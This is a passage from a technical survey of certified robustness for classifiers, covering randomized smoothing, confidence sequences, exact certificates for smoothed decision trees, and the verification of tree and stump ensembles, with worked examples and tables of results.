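The Clopper–Pearson interval is more conservative than necessary. If the true share is above 0.99993, no result from 100,000 votes can give a lower bound that is too high, so the chance of error is zero instead of the permitted 0.1%. Voráček's version adjusts the bound using a random number W between 0 and 1. After a unanimous result from n votes, the bound becomes (0.001/W)^(1/n), which equals the usual value when W = 1 and rises as W gets smaller. The chance of error is then exactly 0.1%, and Voráček proves that no other interval with the same confidence is better at excluding shares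 that are too low.

The improvement barely raises the zeros in the ImageNet table. At α = 0.5 and three changed channels, a unanimous vote would produce a certificate only if W were below about 0.0032, which happens 0.3% of the time. The experimenter must draw W only once for each input, because redrawing it until the certificate succeeds would invalidate the guarantee.

A larger saving comes from confidence sequences, which give a new interval as votes arrive, with at most a 0.1% chance that any of the intervals is ever wrong. The experimenter can stop as soon as the answer is clear, or continue beyond 100,000 votes if it isn't. An ordinary interval allows neither, because deciding whether to continue after seeing the result increases the chance of error.

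One of Voráček's two methods updates the interval only when the number of votes reaches a power of two, and gives each later update a smaller part of the permitted error. The other uses a hypothetical gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if the true share were s. In a fair game, the gambler has at most a 0.1% chance of ever reaching 1,000 units, so we can rule out s if the gambler reaches that amount.

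Certification with the single-bit noise requires a vote share above 0.875. If every vote goes to the same class, the betting method rules out vote shares of 0.875 or less after 73 votes. An ordinary confidence interval needs only 52 votes, but the experimenter must choose that number in advance.

Voráček tested the methods on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise. The task was to decide whether each image had a certificate at a given L2 radius.

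| L2 radius | Earlier adaptive method | Power-of-two method | Betting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 copies | 635 copies | 531 copies |
| 1.25 | 3,593 copies | 2,557 copies | 2,169 copies |
| 2 | 4,623 copies | 2,670 copies | 2,130 copies |

The earlier method, by Horváth and colleagues, tries up to four fixed sample sizes in turn. All three methods keep the usual guarantee, which limits the chance of error for each input. They work for any noise because they only estimate a vote share. The saving in samples is largest when the true share is far from the required one. When the required share is close to 1, certifying even a perfectly consistent classifier takes a very large sample.

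### Guarantees that hold on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reduces computation further by weakening the guarantee. Its "proxy certificate" runs the classifier on one noisy copy of the input and approves the prediction if the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the experimenter first runs an ordinary certificate on a few hundred unlabelled inputs. The experimenter then chooses a threshold at which the proxy approves few of the inputs that failed the ordinary certificate, since only those can be falsely approved.

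The guarantee is marginal: it holds on average over future inputs and over the random choice of calibration inputs. With the paper's default setting, on average at most 5% of inputs receive approval after an attack has changed their prediction. The rate may be higher for a rare class or an unusual kind of input, and approval does not prove anything about a particular image. The guarantee also assumes that the clean versions of future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs.

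On ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies certified 70.1% of predictions. The proxy approved 56.1% with 51 runs of the network, 50 of them to choose the class. At radius 0.5, the figures were 54.7% and 29.0%. The proxy can also be run first, with the full certificate used only for the inputs it rejects. At radius 0.14, this combination approved 72.4% of predictions and took 829 runs on average.

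The proxy weakens at larger radii because an attack can raise the false-approval rate further. With σ = 0.5, keeping the rate below 5% under attack requires a clean-input rate below 2.7% for radius 0.14, 0.41% for radius 0.5 and 0.08% for radius 0.75. A calibration set of 500 inputs is too small to establish a rate below about 0.2%, and the paper reports no ResNet result at radius 0.75.

The experiments covered L2 changes to images and insertions into text, but no L0 attacks on images. The simplest version would fail for ablation with 45 of 784 pixels visible, because one changed pixel can alter the approval probability by 0.057. This exceeds the 5% allowance, so the proxy could never approve anything. A version that uses many noisy copies during calibration avoids this by allowing for the 0.057 change only on inputs that fail the ordinary certificate.

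### Certificates and security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Published experiments start with a clean test image and a known label, but a deployed classifier may receive an image that an attacker has already altered. A certificate shows that nearby inputs get the same class, not that the class is correct, so an adversarial example can have a certificate too. In an extreme case, a classifier that returns the same class everywhere with a vote share of 0.75 has a certificate for every input but is usually wrong. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a defender can't tell from the existence of a certificate whether an attack has taken place.

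They also warn that certified radii can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend giving only trusted users access to the radii. They worry that the word "guarantee" encourages complacency, since a certificate for one kind of change may not cover others, such as rotating an image. They argue that partial protection is not necessarily better than none, because a false sense of security may lead people to neglect other defences.

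Because the L0 distance is symmetric, a stronger reply is possible. If the attacker changed at most r coordinates, a certificate of radius r at the received input also covers the clean one, so g returns the same class for both. The defender still doesn't know whether there was an attack, but does know that any attack didn't change g's answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses certificates in this way, and deletion certificates are used similarly on graphs that an adversary has already altered. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays the same if the attacker's limit is known. The prediction may still be wrong, since the certificate doesn't guarantee that g classified the clean input correctly.

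This reply depends on choosing r correctly, because an attacker who changes six pixels may produce a wrong prediction with a certified radius of five. The reply also requires a certificate at the altered input, where the vote share may be lower. For the single-bit noise, a clean vote share above 0.875 ensures that one flipped bit cannot change g's answer, but the share after the flip may be only just above one half. To guarantee that the altered input also has a certificate for one flip, the clean share must exceed 0.96875, the requirement for two flips.

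## Exact certificates for smoothed decision trees

The certificates so far use only the base classifier's vote share. For a decision tree, one can do better by analyzing the tree itself. Lee and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the lowest vote share that any r changes to the input can cause. The result is exact, so if the algorithm does not certify a prediction, some input within the radius lowers the vote share to one half or less.

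### What knowledge of the tree adds

Starting at the root, a decision tree sends an input left or right at each split according to the value of one feature, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the output. The tree therefore shows how much its output depends on each feature, which a vote share does not show.

Knowing only that the base classifier is some tree would not always help, because the worst classifier for two flipped bits, described earlier, is equivalent to a tree with two splits. It tests the first bit, returns the class if that bit is unflipped, and otherwise tests the second. The improvement comes from knowing which tree the classifier is, although Lee and colleagues present the tree as an assumption about the type of classifier.

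The algorithm covers binary inputs, two classes and trees that use each feature at most once in the entire tree. The last condition rules out some simple functions, such as a majority vote of three bits, because after testing one bit the tree must be able to test the other two in both branches.

### The exact vote share

Replacement noise, which keeps each bit with probability α, can send a noisy copy to any leaf. The vote share is therefore the average of the leaf outputs, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf.

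Let V(i) be the probability that a noisy copy that has reached node i ends with output 1. At a leaf, V(i) is simply the leaf's output. At a split, an input turns right if the feature is 1. Let a be the probability that a noisy copy turns right, which is α if x has a 1 there and 1 − α if it has a 0. Then

V(i) = a V(right) + (1 − a) V(left),

where "right" and "left" are the two nodes below i. Working upwards from the leaves gives V at the root, which is the vote share of class 1. This calculation needs no sampling and has no confidence level. It can also establish a vote share of 0.99999, which is out of reach for 100,000 sampled copies.

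Changing the feature at node i swaps the probabilities of turning right and left. With α = 0.8, this changes V(i) by 0.6 times the difference between V(right) and V(left). The effect on the tree's vote share is smaller because only some copies reach node i. If the node is three splits below the root on x's own path, a copy reaches it with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so the change moves the vote share by at most 0.6 × 0.512 ≈ 0.31.

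### Finding the worst r changes

Changes interact, so an adversary who picks the r features with the largest individual effects may not find the strongest attack. For example, changing the root's feature sends most copies into the other half of the tree, where different features matter most. Lee and colleagues handle this with dynamic programming, which solves the problem for small parts of the tree and combines the answers.

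Let W(i, r) be the lowest value of V(i) that the adversary can reach with at most r changes to the features tested at node i or below it. At a leaf, W(i, r) is the leaf's output for every r. At a split, the adversary has two options.

If the adversary leaves the feature at node i alone, all r changes are available for the two subtrees. The lowest value is the minimum, over s from 0 to r, of

a W(right, s) + (1 − a) W(left, r − s).

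If the adversary changes the feature, the turning probabilities swap and r − 1 changes remain. The lowest value is then the minimum, over s from 0 to r − 1, of

(1 − a) W(right, s) + a W(left, r − 1 − s).

W(i, r) is the smaller of the two results. At the root, it is the lowest vote share of class 1 over the ball of radius r, and a prediction of class 1 is stable if this share exceeds one half. When the smoothed classifier returns 0, the same calculation works with the two classes swapped at the leaves. Recording which option gave each minimum also makes it possible to recover the most damaging input.

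Computing W for every radius up to R requires checking (R + 1)² combinations per split. A complete tree of depth ten has 1,023 splits, so finding the worst five changes requires checking about 37,000 combinations. Testing every alteration of a 1,024-bit fingerprint individually would mean checking the 9.3 trillion counted earlier.

### A tree with seven features

Let all seven features of x equal 1, and let α = 0.8. The root tests one feature, and each branch has three features of its own and outputs 1 if any of them is 1. (Each branch tests its features in turn and stops at the first 1.)

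A branch outputs 0 only if all three of its noisy bits are 0, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Each branch therefore outputs 1 with probability 0.992, and so does the whole tree. If the adversary changes one, two or three features in a branch, its probability of outputting 1 falls to 0.968, 0.872 or 0.488, respectively.

The clean input goes right at the root, so 80% of the noisy copies go to the right branch. The best attack therefore first changes the features tested in that branch. With three changes, the vote share is 0.8 × 0.488 + 0.2 × 0.992 = 0.589.

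| Changes r | Bound from the vote share alone | Exact worst vote share | Most damaging changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.968 | 0.973 | One feature on the right |
| 2 | 0.872 | 0.896 | Two on the right |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.589 | All three on the right |
| 4 | 0.488 | 0.584 | Three on the right, one on the left |
| 5 | 0.258 | 0.565 | Three on the right, two on the left |
| 6 | 0.242 | 0.488 | All three on both sides |

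The classifier-agnostic certificate reaches only r = 2, whereas the exact radius is 5. At r = 3, the worst classifier with vote share 0.992 is the right-hand branch alone, which depends on only three bits and returns 1 unless the noise flips all of them. In the actual tree, a fifth of the copies go to the left-hand branch, which an attack on the right-hand branch doesn't affect.

The same tree without smoothing has an exact radius of 2, because changing the three features on the right sends x to a leaf with output 0. Smoothing therefore makes this tree's predictions more stable, although the agnostic certificate cannot show it.

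### Why each feature may appear only once

Suppose the left-hand branch tests the same three features as the right-hand one. The vote share is still 0.992, and the recursion for V still computes it correctly. But three changes can now lower the vote share in both branches, and the true worst vote share at r = 3 is 0.488. The dynamic program treats the branches as separate, so it counts a change to a shared feature twice, once for each branch. It would report 0.589 and certify a radius of 5, when the true radius is 2.

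A repeated feature can also make the result too pessimistic. Suppose both features of an input are 1, the right branch outputs the second feature, and the left branch outputs its opposite. One change can lower the vote share from 0.68 to 0.32, but no further. The dynamic program returns 0.20 because it lets the second feature be 0 in the right branch and 1 in the left branch at the same time.

If a feature appears twice on one path, the recursion gets even the vote share wrong. Suppose a bit is 1 with probability 0.8 after noise is added. A tree that tests this bit twice and outputs 1 if both tests return 1 has a vote share of 0.8, but the recursion gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 because it treats the noise as independent at each split. This is harmless in practice for binary data because the second test is redundant and can be deleted.

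### Training a tree for noisy inputs

An ordinary training algorithm divides the examples at each split, so each example ends up in one leaf. Under noise, every example can reach every leaf. Lee and colleagues therefore keep all the training examples at every node and weight each by its probability of reaching that node. The weight starts at 1, and each split multiplies it by α if the branch matches the example's own value and by 1 − α if it doesn't.

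The algorithm chooses the feature that best separates the weighted classes, as measured by Gini impurity. If a fraction w of the weight at a node belongs to class 1, the impurity is

1 − w² − (1 − w)²,

which is 0 for a node with a single class and 0.5 for an even mixture. With weights of only 0 and 1, this is the usual Gini measure.

Suppose a dataset has two examples from each class and one bit that equals the class label, 0 or 1. An ordinary algorithm would split on this bit, reach an impurity of 0 and stop. With α = 0.8, the right-hand node holds 80% class 1 and 20% class 0, so its impurity is 0.32. Splitting that node on a second, identical bit lowers the impurity of the purer of the next two nodes to 0.11. The weighting therefore favors redundant tests, which an ordinary algorithm would not add but which help a smoothed tree withstand noise and attacks.

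To keep the dynamic program valid, the algorithm fills the tree level by level and considers only features it has not already used, so fewer remain for later nodes. On 1,024-bit fingerprints, a complete tree of depth ten uses 1,023 bits, and only two are left to choose from at the last split.

### The molecule experiment

Lee and colleagues tested the method on BACE, a set of 1,513 molecules in two classes, named after an enzyme that some of them inhibit. The inputs were the 1,024-bit fingerprints described at the start. They split the molecules into training (80%), validation (10%) and test (10%) sets, with no core structure appearing in more than one set. On the validation set, they selected α = 0.8 for the smoothed tree and a depth limit of ten, the largest they tried, for both the smoothed tree and an ordinary one.

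Chemists usually judge such classifiers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive molecule scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. For the smoothed tree, the score is the vote share of class 1. The experiment used a robust version of AUC, in which an adversary may alter a given proportion of the test molecules, changing at most r bits in each.

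The adversary does the most damage to the AUC by making a positive molecule's score as low as possible or a negative molecule's score as high as possible. The dynamic program can therefore find the worst version of each molecule separately. The choice of which molecules to alter must be made jointly, because the effect of lowering one score depends on the others, and Lee and colleagues solve this problem with integer programming. Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.2. Three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. If the adversary can lower the first positive's score to 0.1, only one pair remains in order and the AUC falls to 0.25.

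For the ordinary tree, changing one bit was always enough to give a positive molecule a score of 0 or a negative one a score of 1. A molecule passes at most ten splits, so one change can redirect it to at most ten other leaves, and one of them always had the opposite extreme score. Further changes made no difference, and an adversary who could alter every test molecule would reduce the AUC to zero. The smoothed tree had a higher robust AUC throughout. Noise leaves all ten bits on a path intact only 11% of the time, so the smoothed tree's score combines many leaves, and no single change can replace them all.

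Lee and colleagues also compared the exact worst vote share with the agnostic bound. On average over the training molecules, the exact value was higher by 0.358 for one change and 0.402 for two. These gaps are large, since the difference cannot exceed 0.6 in either case at α = 0.8. So much of the drop that the agnostic bound allows for cannot happen in this tree.

However, the evidence is narrow, coming from a single dataset with about 150 test molecules and one restricted kind of tree, although a random division of the data gave similar results. The gaps are averages over training data, and Lee and colleagues do not convert them into certified accuracy, so we can't tell from them how many additional predictions the exact method certifies. The comparison tree was also a weak baseline, since nothing in its training encouraged robustness.

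### Exact verification without smoothing

A single decision tree can be verified without noise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that the inputs reaching a given leaf form a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. The L0 distance from x to the box is the number of features of x outside their limits. The distance to the nearest leaf with a different class gives the exact radius. Features may have any numerical value, and the tree may test the same feature repeatedly, because an unsmoothed input follows only one path and repeated tests only narrow the box.

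Accurate tree models usually combine many trees. The easiest case is an ensemble of stumps, trees with a single split. The ensemble adds up the stumps' scores and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. Wang and colleagues group the stumps by feature and calculate how far a change to each feature can lower the total. Changing r features can lower it by at most the sum of the r largest reductions. If the total is 1.0 and the largest possible reductions are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, one change cannot alter the prediction but two can.

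They applied this check to ensembles of 20 stumps trained with an earlier method to withstand small changes to every feature at once. Each dataset has two classes.

| Data | Correct on clean inputs | Correct under any one change | Average number of changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 or 5 | 98.3% | 95.5% | 3.33 |
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 95.5% | 73.6% | 1.22 |
| Shoe images | 92.5% | 83.7% | 2.09 |
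| Breast cancer | 95.6% | 4.4% | 0.04 |
| Diabetes | 70.8% | 0% | 0 |

The check took at most 0.012 seconds per input. On the two medical datasets, changing one feature could overturn almost every correct prediction, so training against small changes gave almost no protection against large changes to a single measurement.

Deeper trees make the problem much harder. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in 2016 that exact verification of general tree ensembles is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Verification is hard because attacks on different trees can conflict. Suppose a feature equals 11, one tree errs if the feature falls below 10, and another errs if it rises above 12. An adversary can change the feature to make either tree err, but not both, because the feature can't be below 10 and above 12 at once.

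### Ensembles built for verification

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) avoids these conflicts by restricting the ensemble. In a "large-spread" ensemble, the thresholds that different trees use for the same feature differ by more than twice the adversary's budget, so no permitted change to that feature can affect two trees. An L0 adversary may change a feature by any amount, so no distance between thresholds is large enough, and the condition can hold only if different trees share no features.

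The large-spread condition closely resembles the restriction that Lee and colleagues impose. They keep the features of neighbouring subtrees separate, while the large-spread condition keeps the features of whole trees separate but lets a feature recur within one tree. Under both restrictions, the sizes of separate attacks add up.

With majority voting, verification is then simple. The verifier finds the fewest changes that make each tree vote for the wrong class, then adds up the smallest of these numbers until a majority of the trees is included. If five trees need 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6 changes, fooling a majority of three takes five changes, so the prediction withstands any four. The 2023 experiments did not include L0 attacks.

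*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), extends the method to boosted trees, whose scores add up as they do for stumps. In each tree, the adversary can choose among several leaves, which require different numbers of feature changes and give different gains in score. Suppose one tree gives a gain of 0.2 for one change or 0.9 for three, and another gives 0.5 for two. With three changes, the best attack uses all of them on the first tree, because splitting them gains only 0.7. This is a knapsack problem in which the adversary can choose at most one leaf per tree. The algorithm goes through the trees one at a time and records the largest gain for each number of changes, much as the dynamic program for a smoothed tree does for its subtrees.

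The paper's own algorithm solves L0 verification for these ensembles in polynomial time, although the paper states that the problem remains NP-hard. A budget larger than the number of features doesn't help the adversary, so the algorithm takes at most roughly as many steps as the number of leaves times the number of features. The hardness proof represents each integer s by a tree with s splits. Writing out this tree takes time proportional to s, which is exponential in the number of digits of s, so the construction is not polynomial.

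The experiments compared large-spread ensembles with ordinary boosted ensembles on two-class problems. Verifying the ordinary ensembles required integer programming, which was limited to ten seconds per input. Where verification timed out, the table gives the range of possible values.

| Data and ensemble | Correct on clean inputs | Correct under any 1 change | Any 2 changes | Any 3 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
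| Digits 2 or 6, ordinary | 99% | 56–98% | 46–88% | 23–65% |
| Digits 2 or 6, large-spread | 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Clothing images, ordinary | 97% | 94% | 90% | 86% |
| Clothing images, large-spread | 96% | 96% | 90% | 85% |
| Web spam, ordinary | 99% | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Web spam, large-spread | 96% | 91% | 86% | 79% |

On the digits, the large-spread ensemble is far more robust than the ordinary one and no less accurate. One likely reason is that each pixel can influence only one tree, just as each pixel affects only one vote in Hammoudeh and Lowd's partitioned ensembles. But the large-spread ensemble has no such advantage on the clothing images at two or three changes, so the restriction doesn't guarantee greater robustness. On web spam, the restriction lowers accuracy by three points but makes exact verification possible, since integer programming timed out on more than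 90% of the inputs. Verifying 500 spam inputs took 2 seconds for the large-spread ensemble, compared with 902 seconds for an ordinary ensemble of the same size that Calzavara and colleagues trained.

These figures weaken the case for smoothing when the user is free to choose the model. A large-spread ensemble gives an exact answer for the classifier that runs, accepts numerical features and combines many trees. The smoothed tree has to accept noise in its inputs and is limited to binary features, but averaging over noise can make its predictions more stable, as in the seven-feature example. None of these papers tests both models on the same data, so it is unclear which would certify more.

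### From single inputs to the whole input space

Recent work on tree ensembles also studies properties that don't depend on a particular test input. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) studies whether an ensemble is sensitive to a chosen set of features, meaning that there are two inputs, anywhere in the input space, that differ only in those features but are classified differently. If the features are protected attributes such as race or gender, such a pair is evidence of unfairness.

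A single pair gives little information about how common the problem is, so Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, count the affected parts of the input space. The thresholds in the trees divide that space into regions where the ensemble's output is constant. Their program, XCount, estimates how many regions can be matched with another region that differs only in the chosen features and has an output that differs by more than a set margin. It breaks the problem into overlapping parts, counts each separately and corrects for the overlap. The error is guaranteed to stay within a limit at a stated confidence level.

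XCount was about ten times as fast as the alternatives in tests on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, with 10 to 100 trees of depth three to six. The count fell when training penalised complex trees, which suggests it can help developers compare models.

The count measures distance differently from the certificates above. XCount represents each feature by one bit per threshold and limits the number of bits that may differ. If the trees test whether age is below 20, 40 or 60, changing an age from 18 to 65 alters three bits but is only one change in L0 distance. To cover arbitrary changes to a set of features, the limit must be at least the total number of thresholds for those features. The count also gives every region equal weight, so a high count may partly reflect combinations of feature values that no real input has.

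## Stump ensembles and other knowledge about the classifier

Lee and colleagues' exact method handles only one tree. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) apply smoothing to large ensembles of stumps in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*. They compute the vote share without sampling, but they don't search for the worst change to a numerical feature.

### The vote share of an ensemble

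Each stump outputs one of two numbers between 0 and 1, depending on which side of its threshold the feature lies. The ensemble averages the outputs of its M stumps and returns class 1 if the average exceeds one half. The vote share of class 1 is the probability that a noisy input gives an average above one half.

Stumps that test the same feature receive the same noisy value, so their outputs are not independent. Horváth and colleagues therefore add up the stumps on each feature to form a "meta-stump", a step function of that feature alone. Because the noise is independent across features, the outputs of the meta-stumps are independent too.

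An example ensemble has three stumps. Two test feature A, with thresholds 0.2 and 0.6, and each outputs 0.7 if A is above its threshold and 0.3 otherwise. The third outputs 1 if feature B is above 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise. The input has A = 0.7 and B = 0.9, and the noise is uniform between −1 and 1. The ensemble predicts class 1 if the three outputs add up to more than 1.5.

| Noisy value of A | Probability | Total if noisy B is at most 0.5 (probability 0.3) | Total if noisy B is above 0.5 (probability 0.7) |
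|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Above 0.6 | 0.55 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Only the totals 0.8 and 1.2 lose, with a combined probability of 0.135, so the vote share is 0.865. Treating the two stumps on A as independent would give 0.824.

Hundreds of features have too many combinations to list. The dynamic program instead goes through the features one at a time and records only the possible totals and their probabilities, merging combinations with the same total, such as the two that give 1.6. To keep the list short, Horváth and colleagues round every stump output to a multiple of 0.01, which leaves at most 100M + 1 totals. They also use the rounded ensemble to make the predictions, so rounding doesn't invalidate the proof. Certifying about 2,000 images with more than 500 stumps took three seconds.

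Calculating the vote shares exactly removes the limit that sampling puts on the certified radius. For an ensemble that distinguishes the digits 1 and 5 under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, sampling 100,000 noisy copies certified 78.1% of images at L2 radius 1.5 and none at radius 2. The exact calculation certified 79.0% at radius 1.5 and 65.3% at radius 2. Under uniform noise the two methods gave almost the same results, because the L1 radius rises only in proportion to the vote share. A user can also run the smoothed ensemble itself instead of a sampled vote, which might disagree with it.

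### An exact vote share but a conservative radius

Horváth and colleagues compute the radius by putting the exact vote share p into the usual classifier-agnostic formulas, γ(2p − 1) for L1 and σ Φ⁻¹(p) for L2. The radius still has to hold for every base classifier with that vote share.

In the example, the formula gives an L1 radius of 0.73. But class 1 loses only when noisy A is at most 0.6 and noisy B is at most 0.5. The smallest change that makes this happen half the time lowers A by 0.51 and B by 0.81, a total of 1.33. The certified radius is therefore just over half the true radius. Lee and colleagues' dynamic program has no such gap, because it also finds the worst alteration exactly.

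### Categories and numbers together

Horváth and colleagues add no noise to categorical features. Each category has a fixed output, so changing a category shifts every possible total by the same amount. The algorithm finds the worst case for r₀ changes by adding up the r₀ largest drops, much as Wang and colleagues do for unsmoothed stumps. It then recomputes the vote share with every total lowered by that sum. The result is exact when only categorical features change.

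Suppose the example also has a job category that outputs 0.625 but could output 0.375. With four outputs, class 1 needs a total above 2. The vote share is still 0.865, because 1.6 + 0.625 exceeds 2. If the category changes, 1.6 + 0.375 is just under 2, and the vote share drops to 0.525. The formula for uniform noise then gives an L1 radius of 0.05. So the prediction stays the same even if an adversary changes the category and moves A and B by less than 0.05 in total.

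This joint certificate combines an L0 limit on changes to the categories with an Lp limit on changes to the numbers. It doesn't cover an adversary who can overwrite a numerical field with any value.

The main test used Adult, a census dataset with eight categorical and six numerical features. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The table gives balanced certified accuracy, which is the average of the certified accuracies for the two classes. The L2 radius is measured in standard deviations of the numerical features.

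| Features used and categories changed | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 74.9% | 65.7% | 42.4% | 14.5% |
| Both, no category changed | 77.5% | 73.9% | 68.1% | 48.7% |
| Both, any 1 changed | 66.0% | 61.7% | 53.9% | 34.3% |
| Both, any 2 changed | 51.4% | 46.2% | 37.5% | 21.5% |
| Both, any 3 changed | 36.7% | 31.4% | 24.1% | 10.3% |

Adding the categories makes predictions much more stable against numerical changes. However, a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 50% in every cell, so the certificates are useful only for numerical changes alone, or for one changed category combined with small numerical changes.

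All the category outputs in this experiment were 0.375 or 0.625. Letting them vary improved ordinary accuracy slightly but made the worst case significantly worse, because an adversary could then target the most influential features. On a mushroom dataset with 22 features, all categorical, the ensemble classified 90.6% correctly and certified 87.1%, 81.2% and 70.5% against one, two and three changes.

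### Training and results

The training method uses the exact noise distribution too. For each candidate threshold, it computes the probability that each noisy training example falls on either side, and chooses the threshold that best separates the classes. The output on each side is the share of that side's total probability that comes from class 1 examples. For example, if a class 1 example lands on the right with probability 0.7 and an example from the other class does so with probability 0.2, the right-hand output is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2) = 0.78. Horváth and colleagues prove that the threshold and outputs chosen this way together maximise the expected log-likelihood of the labels under noise.

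On breast-cancer data with σ = 1, this method certified 86.1% of test cases at L2 radius 0.5, compared with 75.2% for training on randomly perturbed examples and 25.5% for training on clean data.

The simplest ensemble has one stump per feature, all with equal weight. Two boosting methods improve on it. One adds stumps that correct the score at the percentile that decides certification, instead of the median score. The other trains 20 ensembles one after another, giving more weight to examples that the latest ensemble fails to certify, and combines the ensembles by a weighted vote.

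The table compares certified accuracy with that of the unsmoothed stump ensembles of Wang and colleagues.

| Data | L1 radius | Wang and colleagues | Equal-weight stumps | Boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.0 | 64.2% | 81.0% | 83.9% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 68.2% | 69.5% | 72.1% |
| Shoe images | 0.5 | 67.8% | 83.3% | 84.2% |
| Digits, 1 or 5 | 1.0 | 83.8% | 94.1% | 98.1% |
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 1.0 | 66.5% | 93.9% | 94.1% |

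The largest gain was for the digits 2 and 6 at L2 radius 0.8, where certified accuracy rose from 23.0% to 89.6%.

Pixels lie between 0 and 1, so a certificate at L1 radius k covers any change to k pixels. With uniform noise between −16 and 16, the equal-weight ensemble for 2 and 6 certified 95.0% of images at radius 1, 90.6% at radius 3 and 82.7% at radius 5. Wang and colleagues' stumps certified 73.6% at one pixel, and the large-spread tree ensembles certified 96% at three. The overlap formula for uniform noise would certify more than the L1 formula, since for ten pixels it requires a vote share of 0.772 instead of 0.8125.

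Stumps tolerate so much noise because training puts their thresholds outside the range of the data. With noise between −2 and 2, every threshold was below −1 or above 1.9, so the stumps respond almost entirely to the noisy values that distinguish black pixels from white ones.

The method extends to deeper trees if no two trees share a feature. A single tree can still test the same feature repeatedly, because the algorithm computes the full range of values that leads to each leaf.

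### Base classifiers that never answer at random

The experimenter usually knows much less about the base classifier f when it is a neural network. Any additional fact about f still rules out some of the classifiers that a worst-case bound must cover, just as rounding ruled out the worst classifier for Gaussian noise.

Chen and colleagues also consider base functions that output only 0 or 1. These functions always give the same answer on the same copy, unlike the worst classifier in Lemma 2. The fractional knapsack then becomes a 0-1 knapsack, in which the worst classifier must take each copy whole or leave it out. The total weight must be at least the lower bound on p, because whole copies may not add up to the bound exactly.

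The difference can be large for very short inputs. For the single bit with α = 0.8, the only possible vote share above 0.8 is 1. A lower bound of 0.85 therefore proves that f returns the class for both values of the bit, so flipping it cannot change the prediction. The fractional calculation does not certify this prediction.

| Bits in the input, one flipped by the adversary | Required vote share, fractional | Required vote share, 0-1 |
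|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.840 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.872 |

Bits that the adversary does not change cancel in the fractional problem, but here they divide the copies into smaller pieces. Copies with the original bit contribute 0.2 to the vote share at x′, leaving room for 0.3 more before it reaches one half. With two bits, the remaining copies form pieces with probabilities 0.64 and 0.16 at x′, and only the smaller one fits. With three bits, pieces of 0.128, 0.128 and 0.032 fit together and nearly fill the gap. For a 1,024-bit fingerprint, the improvement is negligible.

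The small pieces also make the exact solution slow. The fractional solver merges all copies with the same likelihood ratio, while the 0-1 solver has to consider each copy and record every total weight the copies can produce. The numbers of copies and totals can both grow exponentially with the length of the input. Chen and colleagues used the fractional solver for all their reported certificates.

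The assumption also needs checking, because a system that first repairs a noisy text by sampling from a language model can give different answers for the same noisy text, even if each answer is just yes or no.

### A second noise distribution

In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) obtain more information about f by also running it under a second kind of noise. The smoothed classifier still uses only the original noise, and the second vote share, q, is used only in the proof. The worst classifier must now have a vote share of p under the first noise and q under the second, so the guaranteed vote share at x′ is never lower than with p alone and can be higher.

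The second distribution is a version of the noise that never moves the input by more than a fixed distance. If q is close to 1, nearly all the classifier's mistakes occur on copies moved farther than that. This rules out the classifier with a flat decision boundary that is the worst case for ordinary Gaussian noise, because its mistakes begin at a distance of only σ Φ⁻¹(p) from x.

Li and colleagues develop the method for continuous noise, but the same constraint works for bits. For example, the noise might keep each bit of a very long binary input with probability 0.8, and the vote share might be 0.85. The second distribution then draws only from the half of the noisy copies with the fewest flips.

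If q = 1, all the mistakes fall in the heavily perturbed half. Copies in that half with the adversary's bit flipped have a total probability of about 0.1, so at most 0.1 of the 0.15 can be the most damaging kind, which become four times as likely at x′. The other 0.05 become a quarter as likely. The vote share at x′ is therefore at least 1 − 0.4 − 0.0125 ≈ 0.59, so the prediction is stable. If q is also 0.85, each half can contain 0.075 of the damaging mistakes, and the guaranteed vote share is 0.4, the same as without the second sample. The extra vote share helps here only because it shows that the mistakes are concentrated among heavily perturbed copies.

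Li and colleagues prove that, with two classes, the certificate is exact if the second distribution covers exactly the region where f returns one of them. The two vote shares then determine f completely, apart from a set of probability zero. Using this result would require already knowing that region.

The second result assumes that f makes no mistakes within a ball around x that contains a fixed share of standard Gaussian noise. For a suitable generalisation of that noise, the certified L2 radius is then at least 0.02σ√d in sufficiently high dimensions, so the matching L∞ radius doesn't shrink as the dimension grows. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' ceiling because the method uses a second vote share. If ImageNet's 150,528 channels are enough for the L2 bound to hold, the bound is 7.8σ, which at σ = 1 would cover any change to 60 channels.

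The practical method uses confidence bounds on both vote shares because sampling cannot prove that a network makes no mistakes in the ball. Li and colleagues report that, with 100,000 samples, this method certifies consistently larger radii than the standard method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

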